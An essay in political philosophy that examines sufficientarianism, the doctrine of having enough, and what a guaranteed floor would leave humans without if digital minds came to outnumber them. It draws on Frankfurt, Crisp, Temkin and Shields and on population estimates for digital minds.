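# What a guaranteed floor leaves humans without in a world shared with digital minds

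## Floors, surplus and a human minority

Sufficientarianism is the view in political philosophy that, when a society distributes what it has, what matters is that each individual has enough income, food, schooling, health care or whatever else a given theory counts. Timmer (2021), in *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism*, connects the view to the common belief that a state should meet its citizens' basic needs, and to policies such as poverty relief.

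Casal (2024), in *Sufficiency, Nature, and the Future*, compares sufficientarianism with rival views using two strangers, one starving and the other slightly hungry. Someone has food for only one of them. On most theories the starving stranger should get it, but for different reasons. A utilitarian agrees if that stranger would benefit most. A prioritarian agrees because a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, and an egalitarian because it narrows the gap between the two. A sufficientarian agrees because the starving stranger is further from having enough, whatever the total benefit or the gap. The theories disagree about what to do with any food left over once both have eaten.

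Among humans, the surplus is wealth above a decent minimum. The stakes would be larger if humans came to share the world with digital minds, meaning minds that run on computer hardware and whose interests would matter morally for their own sake. Suppose that such minds vastly outnumbered humans, and that the law guaranteed every human a comfortable life while everything else went to the digital minds. In time, that would include cosmic resources (the matter and energy beyond Earth that a civilisation could reach). A sufficientarian of the strictest kind would find nothing unjust in this arrangement, but many other people would probably object.

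Few writers have examined this case. Philosophers of sufficiency have written almost entirely about human beings, while writers on digital minds have mostly asked whether such minds could exist, how many there might be and how people should treat them. Little work connects the two debates, so applying one to the other requires inference at nearly every step.

### Frankfurt on having enough

The modern debate goes back to the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who argued in a 1987 essay that economic equality has no moral importance of its own. He proposed instead the doctrine of sufficiency, under which what matters morally about money is that each person has enough. If everyone did, he wrote, it would be of "no moral consequence" that some had more than others.

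Frankfurt held that people have enough money when they are content with the amount they have, or when it would be reasonable for them to be. His later book explains that he means enough for a good life, not just for subsistence, and Rondel (2016) collects the passages in *Egalitarians, sufficientarians, and mathematicians*. A contented person might well accept more money if offered it, but has no active interest in getting it and does not resent going without it.

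Having enough does not depend on what other people have. Somebody can have much less than others and still have a great deal. Part of Frankfurt's argument is that when the condition of the very poor disturbs us, we tend to call the problem inequality, but what moves us is that they have too little.

Contentment is an awkward standard, though. Rondel gives the case of a tycoon who always wants more and so, absurdly, never has enough. He takes the opposite case from the philosopher Robert Goodin, that of a sharecropper who is satisfied with debt peonage because he does not know that employers up North pay better. The clause about reasonable contentment partly answers both. Digital minds would make contentment an even more awkward standard, because a developer could perhaps train one mind to be content with almost nothing and another never to be content, and what each was due would then depend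 on a design decision. A list of objective needs avoids that problem but faces another that Rondel raises. Wherever the line falls on a smooth scale of well-being, a slightly higher or lower line would have been just as defensible.

### Two theses, and the one that concerns surplus

Frankfurt's doctrine combines two claims, which Casal separated in a 2007 article that still frames the debate. Deveaux's *Re-evaluating Sufficientarianism in Light of Evidence of Inequality's Harms* (2017) quotes a statement of the positive thesis, which stresses "the importance of people living above a certain threshold, free from deprivation". The threshold is the level at which an individual counts as having enough. The negative thesis is that no further distributive principle, such as equality or priority to the worse off, applies above the threshold. Pure sufficientarianism combines the two theses.

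Only the negative thesis bears on surplus, the resources that remain once everyone has enough. The positive thesis gives reasons to help those who fall short, and those reasons no longer apply when nobody does. Egalitarians can accept the positive thesis, and as Rondel points out, almost all of them do. Someone could hold that every human and every digital mind must have enough and also that humans are entitled to a tenth of the galaxy. Ruling out the second belief requires the negative thesis.

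Deveaux observes that evidence against the negative thesis would not refute the positive one. A critic who objects to a future in which humans get their minimum and nothing more therefore need not reject the minimum. There are also intermediate positions, such as the shift thesis, which holds that reasons to benefit someone change at the threshold but do not disappear.

Frankfurt himself qualified the negative thesis. In *On Inequality* (2015), he wrote that inequality among people with enough money would be of "no special or deliberate concern", which is milder than his 1987 phrase. He also accepted throughout that inequality can do harm through its effects, for instance on social status, political influence or the health of a democracy, but he valued equality only as a means. By extension, he could object to digital minds owning nearly everything if their wealth let them push humans around,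 but not to the disproportion itself. His critics respond with the indifference objection, which charges that the pure view wrongly ignores inequalities among those who have enough.

### A floor and a share

A floor is an institutional guarantee that nobody falls below a threshold. A human share is a fraction of total resources reserved for humans. The two can provide humans with the same amount at first and very different amounts later.

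Suppose a world has 100 units of resources and a floor guarantees humans 10 of them. If the total grows to 10,000, the floor is still 10, now a thousandth of everything, while a one-tenth share would have grown to 1,000. If the total instead falls to 50, the share shrinks to 5, half of what the floor guarantees.

Floors and shares also differ in who holds them. A floor belongs to each individual, so the resources needed to provide it rise with the number of people. A share belongs to a group, so each member's portion shrinks as the group grows, and the idea of a share doesn't rule out a few humans holding all of it while others starve. A society could adopt both, and a few published proposals put a number on the human share. But the positive thesis supports only the floor, so anyone arguing for a share needs some other principle.

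### What digital minds would be, and how many

Whether any current AI system is a digital mind is disputed, and most established theories support the sceptics. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Shiller (2026) describes digital minds as "largely hypothetical" for now. Shiller allows that current systems might have morally important interests, but only if most mainstream theories of morality or cognition are wrong, or if the systems meet their requirements in some way that is not obvious. The theories also conflict on questions such as whether a system with strong desires but no conscious experience would have any welfare to protect.

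Because so much is unsettled, Shiller relies on five traits that people can observe: goals that stay consistent over time, a stable and distinctive personality, the ability to act in a complex environment, the capacity to learn and change, and general intelligence. A system need not have them all. It scores from one to three on each trait, and the square of the sum, divided by 225, gives a degree of mindedness between zero and one. A future virtual friend, a companion that somebody talks to through a screen, scores 0.87. The method identifies plausible candidates for moral concern, but Shiller deliberately leaves open how many of them would have interests that matter.

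One of his two estimates works through the uses to which people might put such systems, from companions and assistants to researchers and the inhabitants of simulated worlds, and adds up the projected numbers:

| Year | Median | Mean | High (97.5th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4.8 million | 265 million | 2.3 billion |
| 2040 | 561 million | 5.2 billion | 42.5 billion |
| 2050 | 1.3 billion | 12.1 billion | 91.3 billion |

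Today's roughly eight billion people would outnumber digital minds by about six to one under the median estimate for 2050. They would be a minority under the mean estimate, and digital minds would outnumber them by more than ten to one under the high estimate. The mean is so far above the median because a few unlikely scenarios contain enormous populations. Shiller calculated each total by adding the corresponding figures for the separate uses, so the high total assumes that every use reaches its upper limit at once, and the median total is only a rough guide to the middle of the range.

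His other estimate starts from supply. He projects the world's AI computing power, assumes that some fraction of it runs digital minds, and divides that share by the computation one mind needs, which is contested. With rather optimistic growth in chips and a fraction of 0.1%, the result for 2050 is 284 billion digital minds if each needs as much computation as Llama-2 7B, a small language model. If a mind instead needs as much as one estimate attributes to the human brain, the same chips and fraction support only about 400 million, a difference of a factor of about 700.

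None of this is a forecast that humans will be a minority by 2050. The case is stronger for the longer run, because demand for companions and tutors depends on how many humans there are to befriend and teach, whereas research, planning and simulation could use far more minds, with no obvious limit. Shiller also considers free agents, AI systems that pursue their own goals without an assigned role. He expects relatively few, but notes that without regulation some might reproduce, which his model leaves out.

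Digital minds would not gain the surplus just by being numerous. Shiller assumes that people will build them, at least in the near future, to serve human needs. Many of the minds he counts would be active only a small part of the time, and he guesses six hours a week for a virtual friend. A billion such companions might own nothing. The scenario that tests sufficientarianism requires digital minds that can hold resources and use them for their own ends, and his estimates give no particular reason to expect such minds to be a majority soon.

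### What the pure view permits and what it requires

Suppose that such minds do exist and that everyone, human and digital, has enough. The pure view then permits the whole surplus to pass out of human hands. Casal draws on the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's distinction between a claim right, which means that others owe the holder something, and a liberty right, which means only that the holder has no duty to refrain. Casal describes a familiar version of sufficientarianism that gives agents a liberty right to transform natural resources for their own benefit, provided that all present and future people have enough. If that version extends to digital minds and to space, a digital mind that takes over an empty star system wrongs nobody, because humans had a claim only to enough and already have it.

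The same reasoning gives digital minds no claim to the surplus either. Humans could take the star system first and keep it, provided again that every digital mind has enough. The conclusion that the surplus *must* go to digital minds requires a principle that the negative thesis excludes. A utilitarian might supply one by arguing that some digital minds would be super-beneficiaries, beings that get far more well-being from a given amount of resources than a human can. Casal notes that someone could affirm the positive thesis, reject equality and priority, and reserve all spare resources for other species. Someone could reserve them for digital minds in the same way, but that would still be an extra commitment. Casal herself argues that once everyone has enough, people lose their best justification for further damage to nature. Space is far from her subject, but her argument, if extended to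 it, would favour leaving much of the surplus alone.

On the pure view, if digital minds count morally and some of them lack enough, those with a surplus must help, humans included. Humans could have to give up a good deal, depending on the kind of priority involved. Timmer distinguishes absolute priority, on which benefits below the threshold come before benefits above it regardless of their size or how many people would enjoy them, from weighted priority, which other concerns can outweigh. If digital minds copied themselves faster than anyone could provide for the copies, justice under absolute priority would require every surplus to go to them as it appeared, leaving humans with no more than enough.

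The human minority's floor would not be entirely safe either. Sufficientarianism guarantees everyone enough only when there are enough resources for all. Timmer notes that when there are not, some sufficientarians want to maximise the number of individuals above the threshold. If a digital mind needed fewer resources than a human to reach that threshold, this rule would favour saving the digital minds first. Protecting humans as such would again need a separate argument.

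### What a floor may omit

Even a secure and generous floor may leave out relative status, future options and a part in growth. Status is the most familiar of the three. Rondel imagines a world of millionaires and billionaires in which everyone is well above the threshold for having enough, but the billionaires still dominate the rest. Such a world conflicts with relational equality, the ideal of people relating to one another as equals, without domination or stigma. A human minority could likewise have excellent housing and medicine but very little influence over the decisions that shape its world.

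People set a floor based on what they want and what is possible at the time, so it may not protect options that humans come to want later. If digital minds settle the reachable star systems while humans live contentedly on Earth, humans who later want to leave may find nothing unclaimed, and a guaranteed income would not restore that option.

A fixed floor doesn't guarantee humans a share of growth. This omission is the simplest to describe and perhaps the hardest to evaluate. As total resources multiply, humans would end up with a vanishing fraction of the world's wealth without losing anything they had, which Frankfurt would not consider an injury.

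A defender of the floor can answer all three worries by counting equal standing and some reserve of unclaimed resources as part of having enough, and by raising the floor as the economy grows. But equal standing cannot be measured without looking at what others have, and a floor that rises in step with total resources works much like a share of them. The defender would therefore have to give up Frankfurt's claim that having enough does not depend on what others have.

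## Judgments about cases where everyone has enough

Philosophers who raise the indifference objection rely mostly on thought experiments. They describe people who all have enough, add some inequality among them, and ask whether it matters. Anyone who thinks the inequality matters has a reason to reject the negative thesis.

Suppose that a government needs money for a bridge and that everyone will still have enough no matter who pays. A pure sufficientarian, Casal (2007) writes, "cannot support the preference for progressive over regressive taxes". Corvino (2019), in *Utility, Priorities, and Quiescent Sufficiency*, quotes this remark and stresses that it applies both among the super-rich and between the super-rich and people who barely have enough for a decent life.

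In *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism*, Shields (2012) tries to save the theory by changing what it requires above the threshold. In a later book he rejects the pure view for its "inability to condemn some regressive policies" (quoted in *Why not More Equality?*). Under that view, people who are "contented", in Frankfurt's terms, could end up paying for benefits to the "super-contented", and nobody would have a complaint of justice.

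Kanschik's 2015 article *Why sufficientarianism is not indifferent to progressive taxation* defends sufficientarianism. Sufficientarians can argue that a tax on people just above the threshold could leave them below it after an illness or recession, whereas a tax on billionaires puts nobody at that risk. This is a good reason for progressive taxes in an uncertain world. But it doesn't apply to inequality between two people who are both so far above the threshold that no likely misfortune would bring them below it, and critics of the pure view object to that inequality too.

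Other cases concern the source of an inequality. Knight's *Enough Is Too Much* cites Casal, Temkin and Arneson for the objection that a pure sufficientarian must overlook large advantages that come from a wealthy family, or from racial or religious discrimination, as long as the people who lose out have enough. According to Farrelly's *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?* (2007), Casal concludes that sufficiency can supplement equality and priority but cannot replace them.

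Richard Arneson, an American philosopher, also has a numerical case, but it bears on the claim that bringing people up to the threshold has absolute priority. Set the threshold at 100. In one world A has 200 and B has 99, and in the other both have 100. Sufficientarians who accept absolute priority must prefer the second world, and Knight finds this excessive, especially if A stands for billions of people. Unlike in the tax case, the sufficientarian view here favours a human minority. If one human fell just short of enough, absolute priority could oblige a billion digital minds to give up half of what they had to make up the difference, an extravagant guarantee that would still do nothing for humans who already had enough.

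### Crisp's Beverly Hills

In *Equality, Priority, and Compassion* (2003), the British philosopher Roger Crisp thinks that priority for the worse off does end at some point. He reaches this view through a problem for prioritarians. He assigns a moral weight to each step up in well-being, with 100 for the step from level 1 to level 2, 99 for the next, and so on down to 1 at the top. Ten people are in severe pain at level 1, and 15,000 are flourishing at level 98. Relieving the pain would raise each of the ten to level 51, which is worth 3,775 a person and 37,750 in all. Giving each of the 15,000 a very good chocolate would raise them by one level, which is worth 3 a person and 45,000 in all. A prioritarian who adds up benefits in this way must choose the chocolates over relieving the pain.

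A prioritarian could escape by counting additional beneficiaries for less when they are well off. Crisp devised the Beverly Hills case against that manoeuvre. Someone has fine wine to give to one of two groups, and the figures stand for well-being:

| Choice | 10 Rich | 10,000 Super-rich |
|---|---|---|
| No wine | 80 | 90 |
| Wine for the Rich | 82 | 90 |
| Wine for the Super-rich | 80 | 92 |

If the discount on numbers is steep enough, the ten Rich must get the wine ahead of ten thousand better-off people who would enjoy it as much. Crisp calls this "somewhat absurd". He also makes the much stronger claim that nothing would favour the Rich even if the two groups were the same size, because above some level, benefiting the worse off does not matter more.

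To explain why, he borrows Adam Smith's impartial spectator, an imagined observer who enters into everyone's position without favouring anyone. Crisp's spectator is compassionate, and so gives extra weight to people who are badly off, but feels compassion only for people who lack something important. The spectator would still want a very well-off person with a headache to have a painkiller, but out of ordinary benevolence, which counts everyone's benefits equally. Crisp thinks compassion would still support some transfers to the poor in a society where most people flourish and a poor group has its needs met but little else. His "enough" is therefore well above subsistence.

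Segall, in *What is the Point of Sufficiency?*, objects that compassion is a virtue of whoever does the allocating. If someone rises above the threshold by striking gold, sufficientarians count the outcome as better, although nobody has shown any compassion. Crisp (2003), in *Egalitarianism and Compassion*, had already explained that the spectator is a device for working out what justice requires, and that real feelings don't matter. This answers Segall's example, but if the spectator's compassion only tracks just claims, it cannot explain why those claims end at a threshold. Most of the support for the threshold then has to come from the judgment about the wine.

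### Two sisters and a $20 bill

Larry Temkin, an American egalitarian, does not share that judgment. In *Egalitarianism Defended* (2003), he suspects that the labels mislead. Readers picture one actor who earns $1 million a film and another who earns $20 million, assume that both are equally happy, and see no reason to favour either. Egalitarians can accept that reaction, because on those assumptions neither actor is worse off than the other in well-being.

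Temkin imagines that his two daughters, Andrea and Becky, both have excellent lives by any reasonable standard, but Andrea's is slightly better in every respect, purely through luck. Andrea always finds a $20 bill on her weekly walk, while Becky never finds anything and doesn't envy her. If Temkin saw a bill on the path, he would cover it with his foot until Andrea had passed so that Becky could find it. Since he feels no compassion for Becky, he explains this choice by comparative fairness, the idea that it is bad for one person to be worse off than another through no fault or choice of her own.

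Temkin then keeps the sisters' lives the same but varies how well off everyone else is. In one scenario the sisters are by far the best off among millions of people, in another they are by far the worst off, and in a third Andrea is the best off and Becky the worst off. He thinks it matters more that Becky finds the money in the second and third scenarios than in the first. Crisp's principle gives her no priority in any of them, since she always has enough.

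Crisp agrees that Becky should have the money, but for a different reason. Finding money for the first time would thrill her more than another find would thrill Andrea, so benevolence favours her without any appeal to fairness. He then supposes that Andrea is bound to reach the bill first, and that their father can only leave it or kick it into a stream. On Temkin's view, the father has some reason to kick it, because that would leave a smaller gap between the sisters. Crisp cannot believe this. Temkin can reply that fairness is one value among several and that other reasons may outweigh it, but he has to admit that it gives the father some reason to kick the bill away.

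Crisp also insists that Beverly Hills is a complete world, in which a god rains down wine on the only two groups that exist and there are no starving children elsewhere. His evidence that people can judge so strange a case is that he, Temkin and most of their audiences can. That is thin support, since academic audiences may not resemble other people. In *Sufficient Level and Beverly Hills*, Cholewa specifies the case in three ways, analyses how they affect the initial intuition, and ends with a version of sufficientarianism that has two thresholds.

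### Three versions with digital minds

The philosophers in this dispute were not writing about digital minds, so applying their cases here is an inference. Suppose every human and every digital mind has enough, but digital minds are far more numerous and each is better off than any human.

The first case is a law that takes surplus humans already hold. The threshold is 100, each human has 150 and each digital mind has 1,000. A levy of 40 on every human pays for improvements to the digital minds' data centres, which leaves each human with 110. Anyone who objects to regressive taxes among contented humans should object to this one. Many would also dislike the levy simply because it takes something people had made plans around. Swapping the figures, so that each human has 1,000 and each digital mind 150, separates the two complaints. The levy is then progressive, and the indifference objection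 supports it. Only the complaint about taking remains, and a defender of property rights would have to make it on behalf of a wealthy digital mind too.

Suppose instead that humans keep all they have and a treaty assigns an unclaimed galaxy to digital minds alone. Nobody loses anything, so humans can't complain that something was taken from them. The case is much like that of the $20 bill, which belongs to no one and would go to one of two people who are already flourishing. By Temkin's reasoning, humans have a claim to part of the galaxy, and their claim is stronger because they are the worst-off group.

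Crisp's explanation of the sisters supports the opposite conclusion here. He favours Becky because she would enjoy the find more. Comfortable humans might get little from another galaxy, whereas super-beneficiaries could get a great deal, so benevolence would favour the digital minds. The galaxy case therefore separates two explanations that both fit the case of the $20 bill. Someone who still thinks humans should have part of the galaxy probably cares about fairness, while someone who now favours the digital minds was probably responding to the size of the benefit in both cases.

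Suppose next that humans could never use the galaxy, and that it will stay empty unless digital minds receive it. As in the smaller cases of the bill and the stream, Temkin's view implies that there is some reason to leave it empty. Probably few people would feel the force of that reason, and fewer would act on it. The judgment that humans should receive something is therefore more robust than the judgment that digital minds should receive less.

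The treaty may still be wrong because it excludes humans by name. Discrimination by religion offends people even when its victims are comfortable and had no plans to use what they were denied. If the rule were open to everyone and digital minds arrived first, the distribution could be the same without that insult. It is hard to tell how much of the initial reaction comes from the exclusion and how much from the distribution, so a case meant to test the distribution should use the open rule.

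In the reversed case, ten billion humans hold almost everything, and a million digital minds have secure computing time, work that they enjoy and protection from deletion. Humans then discover a new source of wealth and divide it among themselves. If the earlier objection was that the excluded group was worse off, it must be just as strong here. Many people may find it weaker, perhaps because humans made the digital minds, or because digital minds seem to need so little. But parents who come into money cannot justify leaving out one child by saying that they created her, and a rich digital majority could just as easily tell contented humans that they need very little. The reversed case would probably also arise first, since Shiller assumes that people will initially build digital minds to serve human needs.

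### When humans are the better off

The indifference objection supports whoever is worse off above the threshold, and a human minority might not be. If humans made up 1% of the population and held 10% of the resources, each human would have about eleven times as much as each digital mind. If everyone had enough, Casal's reasoning about taxes would then favour taking from the humans. The indifference objection therefore cannot support a fixed numerical share for humans in that situation, because the share creates the inequality that a critic of the pure view would want to reduce.

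The answer can change if one counts well-being instead of resources. Super-beneficiaries with a small fraction of a human's wealth might still have much better lives, as Temkin's contrast between rich actors and happy ones suggests. Egalitarians would then favor the humans if they count well-being and the digital minds if they count resources. The thought experiments don't settle which measure to use. Most of them stipulate a single scale, and the two measures usually rise and fall together among humans of similar constitution.

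Even on a scale of well-being, priority for the worse off may do little for humans. In Corvino's example, €2,000 can go to Marco or to Giulio, who is richer and happier. Giulio would gain 20 units of utility from the money and Marco 17, so a utilitarian gives it to Giulio. A prioritarian who multiplies Giulio's gain by 5 and Marco's by 7 gets 100 and 119, and gives it to Marco. With those weights, however, Giulio would get the money if it brought him more than 23.8 units, and a super-beneficiary could easily gain more than that. Prioritarians can choose steeper weights, but if the weights are finite, a sufficiently efficient digital mind will still get the money. Temkin's view of fairness gives humans a different kind of claim, which grows stronger as they fall further behind, though he allows that other values may outweigh it.

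### The charge of species privilege

Protecting humans whether or not they are worse off invites the charge of species privilege, that the protection rests only on membership of the species *Homo sapiens*. The usual test is the principle of substrate non-discrimination, from Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014). Under this principle, two beings have the same moral status if they have the same functionality and the same conscious experience, and differ only in the material that implements them. Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare rejecting this principle to racism.

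The principle concerns moral status, not how much anyone should own. It covers only beings that match in function and experience, and many digital minds would not match humans, since they could copy themselves, pause or run at many times human speed. Such differences may justify different treatment. For example, a mind that can make a million copies of itself overnight can hardly have the same right as a human to a fixed income for each descendant. Under the principle, any protection for humans needs a reason that does not depend on species or material, and the same protection must be granted to any digital mind that the reason fits.

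Several claims to more than the floor pass the test of applying equally to humans and digital minds. The worse off can claim part of a windfall whether they are human or digital, and existing owners can claim to keep what they hold. A small minority that cannot defend itself could ask for more than a majority needs, and a million digital minds among ten billion humans could make the same request. Giving humans a tenth of all galaxies because they are human fails the test. A rule that rewards the first arrivals would also fail if its supporters meant to drop it whenever digital minds arrived first.

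Crisp accepts impartiality across species, which leads him to an uncomfortable conclusion. He imagines a thousand humans in considerable pain at well-being level 6 and a contented dog at level 3. If the threshold for compassion is 5, giving the dog better biscuits takes priority over relieving the humans' pain. He is prepared to take this conclusion seriously because an impartial spectator counts a benefit equally whoever receives it. For readers who cannot accept it, he mentions an alternative from the philosopher Jeff McMahan, who judges an individual's fortune partly by comparing its life with the lives open to a being with its capacities. By that measure, a happy dog is not unfortunate, although its well-being is low.

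Compared with super-beneficiaries, humans could be in the position of the dog. If the threshold were set by what digital minds regard as a decent life, even the happiest humans would fall below it and have priority over digital minds doing far better. If each kind were judged by its own possibilities, a human with a good human life would have enough and so would not have this priority. So impartiality doesn't always count against humans. Crisp considers a universe containing trillions of beings with much better lives than anyone on Earth and asks whether the spectator would then set the threshold higher. He finds the question hard, but his intuition is that eighty years of high-quality life on this planet is enough for any being.

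Defenders of humans can also answer the charge by appealing to partiality. Parents may put their own children first, and perhaps humans may likewise favour humans without claiming that humans matter more. This supports what humans do with their own resources, but it gives a digital majority no reason to reserve anything for them, and it would equally permit that majority to favour its own kind. Another reply appeals to doubt. Humans certainly have interests, and whether a given machine has any is disputed, so a cautious society might protect humans more firmly. The principle allows this kind of discrimination because it is based on evidence, but the argument weakens as the evidence improves, and it does not apply in a scenario that assumes the digital minds matter.

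Crisp would distrust the judges as well as their reasons. He conjectures that the idea of comparative fairness grew out of resentment. In his account, a forager is angry when a companion finds more berries, then feels the same anger on behalf of his children, and eventually on behalf of strangers. Temkin answers that people condemn inequalities between ancient clan leaders and their followers, though they have no cause to envy either. With digital minds, however, every human judge belongs to the group that stands to lose. The reversed case is a partial check because the same judges stand to gain there, and only a judgment that holds in both cases is free of the suspicion.

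### Wine, taxes and galaxies

Crisp's Beverly Hills case involves about ten thousand people and a benefit of wine, so a judgment about it may not carry over to cases involving galaxies. Knight repeats the warning that intuitions about very large numbers are unreliable. Part of his own evidence is a pair of cases. Most people would not let one worker suffer electric shocks so that millions could watch a football match without interruption. Yet he thinks it is acceptable for an airport to replace a shabby terminal for the convenience of ten million passengers a year, even though the construction will probably cause a handful of serious injuries. The victim in the first case is a particular individual, while in the second both the victims and the beneficiaries are anonymous.

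In a world with trillions of digital minds, almost everyone would be anonymous, and adding up benefits could override any judgment about individuals. If a trillion digital minds replaced the 15,000 flourishing people in Crisp's example, giving each of them one chocolate would be worth 3 trillion on his prioritarian scale, about 80 million times the value of relieving the ten people in pain. Few people would accept that result, which might show that prioritarians should not simply add up benefits, or that nobody can picture a trillion enjoyments. Crisp's threshold avoids the result by giving the ten absolute priority over trivial benefits to any number of others. It would also protect humans who lacked enough, but not those who had enough.

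Small examples can also mislead in the opposite direction. Widerquist (2010), in *How the Sufficiency Minimum Becomes a Social Maximum*, argues that isolated cases like the chocolates hide the way trivial losses and gains add up to significant ones, and that people shouldn't trust their first reactions until they have looked at enough examples. Taking a bottle of wine from someone in Beverly Hills seems to matter very little. But suppose that each human holds 150 against a threshold of 100, and that a levy takes a hundredth of a unit every year for the benefit of digital minds that are already better off. No single payment would matter much. After 5,000 years, a short time compared with how long it would take to settle galaxies, every human would be down to 100, and a pure sufficientarian would have had no more reason to object to the last payment than to the first.

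## Arguments about what changes above the threshold

A pure sufficientarian cannot object to a levy that gradually reduces comfortable humans to the threshold. In *Just Enough* (2016), the political philosopher Liam Shields keeps the threshold but replaces the negative thesis with the shift thesis. Contributors to a 2017 symposium on the book in the journal *LEAP* asked whether a theory of justice needs a shift at the threshold, and what should happen to the surplus above it.

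### What the shift thesis claims

In *Reply to Critics*, Shields (2017) restates his view as two claims. The first is the positive thesis, which he keeps, adding that the reasons to secure enough for everyone must be more than instrumental. If having enough mattered only as a means to something else, a complete theory of justice could leave it out. The second is the shift thesis, which holds that when a person reaches the threshold, there is "a discontinuity in the rate of change" of the marginal weight of the reasons to benefit them.

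The marginal weight is the strength of the reason to give someone one more unit of a good. Prioritarians also believe that it falls as a person becomes better off, but on the usual version it falls smoothly and no level is special. Suppose that the threshold is 100 units, and that the weight is 100 for somebody who has nothing and falls by 0.9 with each unit, reaching 10 at the threshold. If it then stays at 10 however much more the person gains, there is a shift, because the rate at which the weight falls changes abruptly from 0.9 a unit to zero, even though the weight itself never jumps. If the weight instead drops from 10 to zero at the threshold, the result is the negative thesis, so Shields counts pure sufficientarianism as one kind of shift. He prefers a positive shift, which leaves some distributive reason above the threshold. He rules out only the idea that the same reasons apply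 in the same way on both sides.

Shields's main explanation of why a shift might occur draws on the philosopher Joseph Raz. A principle is satiable if people can meet its demands completely, and insatiable if there is always more to do. A reason to relieve someone's hunger ends when the person has eaten, but a reason to make people happier never ends if happiness has no ceiling. A reason can also weaken without being satiable, since one that halves in weight each time a person's income doubles never reaches zero.

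Raz went further and claimed that the ideals at the foundation of morality and politics are "all diminishing and satiable principles". Edward (2022), who quotes the passage, argues that this is inconsistent with Raz's views about saving lives. Shields needs only one satiable reason that bears on justice. That reason lapses at some level, and the overall case for benefiting the person changes there, whatever other reasons continue. His example is the reason to give people enough autonomy to form their beliefs freely. Raz's stronger claim would undermine a lasting human claim on growth. If every basic principle were satiable, all of them would run out at some level, perhaps a very high one, so a lasting claim needs at least one insatiable reason.

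Shields's other explanation involves two insatiable reasons, one that weakens as a person gains and one that stays constant. If the first has a weight of 500 divided by the person's level and the second always has a weight of 5, the first is stronger below level 100 and the second is stronger above it. But this produces a shift at 100 only if the stronger reason alone counts. If the weights are added together, the total falls smoothly through 100, so a satiable reason is the safer foundation for a threshold.

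Huseby (2017) mentions the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius's suggestion that prioritarianism consists of many small shifts, which would make Shields's view a minimal form of it. The suggestion holds if priority falls in steps, but a smooth curve has no discontinuities, however steep it is.

### Four principles for the surplus

These arguments do not settle how to distribute what remains once everyone has enough. In *Thresholds in Distributive Justice*, Timmer (2021) calls a rule for distribution on one side of a threshold a "range principle", and points out that such a rule could be egalitarian, prioritarian, utilitarian, libertarian or something else. He also notes that one reason can support different rules on the two sides. Equality of opportunity, for example, requires both that people have the resources to pursue opportunities at all and that those above this level are not too unequal.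 Neither Timmer nor Shields discusses digital minds, but we can work out what the main candidate rules would mean for humans who already have enough.

If the principle above the threshold is to maximise total welfare, the surplus goes wherever it does the most good. It would go to super-beneficiaries and, if adding happy individuals counts as an improvement, to newly created digital minds. Humans would have to hand over everything beyond the threshold that a digital mind could put to better use, and the slow levy would become a duty. In this respect they would be worse off than under the pure view, which at least allows comfortable humans to keep what they own. Giving up the negative thesis answers the indifference objection, but it can leave humans with less.

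Priority to the worse off helps humans while they are the worse off. If the priority is weighted, a digital mind that gains enough from a resource will still get it. If it is absolute, as in the maximin rule, which ranks distributions by the position of the worst-off individual, the surplus goes to humans for as long as they are at the bottom, however efficiently digital minds would use it. But developers could create digital minds with exactly enough, and each would have a stronger claim than a human with a modest surplus. A society that kept adding such minds would keep drawing humans down towards the threshold.

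Equality gives humans a more dependable claim, though what they get depends on what is equalised. Equal resources would entitle each human to as much as each digital mind, an amount that would rise as resources per head grew. Humans' combined share would still shrink as digital minds multiplied, and if the population grew faster than resources, each human would also get less. Equal well-being would give each human far more resources than each digital mind, because super-beneficiaries need few resources to live well. A digital majority might fairly complain that this rule rewarded humans for using resources inefficiently.

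A principle of desert would divide the surplus according to what individuals have done. Knight notes that desert theorists usually reward choices or character directed towards moral goals, not output as such, so digital minds might not deserve nearly all the surplus even if they did nearly all the work. In his example, hard-working "saints" and idle "sinners" begin with identical abilities, and anyone in one group could easily have joined the other. This would not be true of humans and digital minds. A human who cannot keep pace with a mind running at a thousand times human speed has not chosen to be idle, and a mind whose developers trained it to love work may not have chosen to be industrious. Luck egalitarians, who accept inequalities only when people are responsible for them, would therefore object to much of the gap. Desert otherwise offers humans little in the long run, since the people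 who built the first digital minds might deserve some credit, but people born centuries later would have had no part in creating them.

Shields also discusses principles about whom one should benefit. Many people think they owe more to their compatriots than to foreigners, but also that it is morally arbitrary who their compatriots are. A threshold might reconcile these beliefs. People could have impartial duties to everyone until all have enough and then be free to favour their compatriots, or the duties could come in the opposite order. The order matters if we apply this idea to humans and digital minds. If impartiality comes first, digital minds must help provide the human floor and may then spend the surplus on themselves. If partiality comes first, each kind looks after its own until it has enough, and humans then have an equal claim on what remains. Putting partiality first would be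 disastrous for a minority that is destitute but very good for one that can support itself.

### Agnosticism and indifference

Pierre-Étienne Vandamme's symposium paper *Why not More Equality?* separates two attitudes to inequality above the threshold. Someone who is indifferent, like Frankfurt, holds that such inequality is not unjust, while an agnostic does not know whether it is, or declines to judge. Vandamme counts Shields as an agnostic and considers agnosticism legitimate, especially for people who want to concentrate on deprivation because it is urgent, they expect wider agreement about it, or it gives clearer guidance.

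Vandamme points out that affluent societies already provide many services above most thresholds and must decide who gets them. Agnostics are therefore mistaken, on this view, if they suppose that ending deprivation will take centuries and so nobody will ever have to divide what remains. The mistake would be much larger in a world where every human and digital mind has enough, because how to divide the surplus would be the only distributive question left. Agnostics would have no answer for humans who asked for a share, and in practice this would favour whoever took the surplus first.

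Vandamme also warns of a "biased sufficientarianism", in which people with more than enough conclude, perhaps unconsciously, that others need only have enough. There would be obvious reason to suspect this bias if a digital majority gave humans a floor and judged the arrangement just, or if humans gave digital minds a floor and kept the rest.

Shields accepts part of the description. He replies that any definition of sufficientarianism has to be agnostic because it must cover many theories, and that his own view is partial because sufficiency is only one component of justice. He rejects the pragmatic reasons, which he finds too dependent on circumstances to support a principle. He is also not neutral about inequality. He doubts that indifference is the right attitude to benefits above the threshold, and in answering another critic he says that equality in distributions matters, though not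 how much or what it should be weighed against.

### Nielsen's defence of the pure view

Nielsen (2017), in *Shielding Sufficientarianism from the Shift*, doubts that sufficientarians need the shift. He thinks two separate lines depict their view better than one line that bends at the threshold. The first line represents the strong reason to bring people up to the threshold, and it ends there. The second represents weaker concerns, such as fairness, that take over above it. This leaves the question of how to weigh the two below the threshold, and Nielsen sees problems with either answer.

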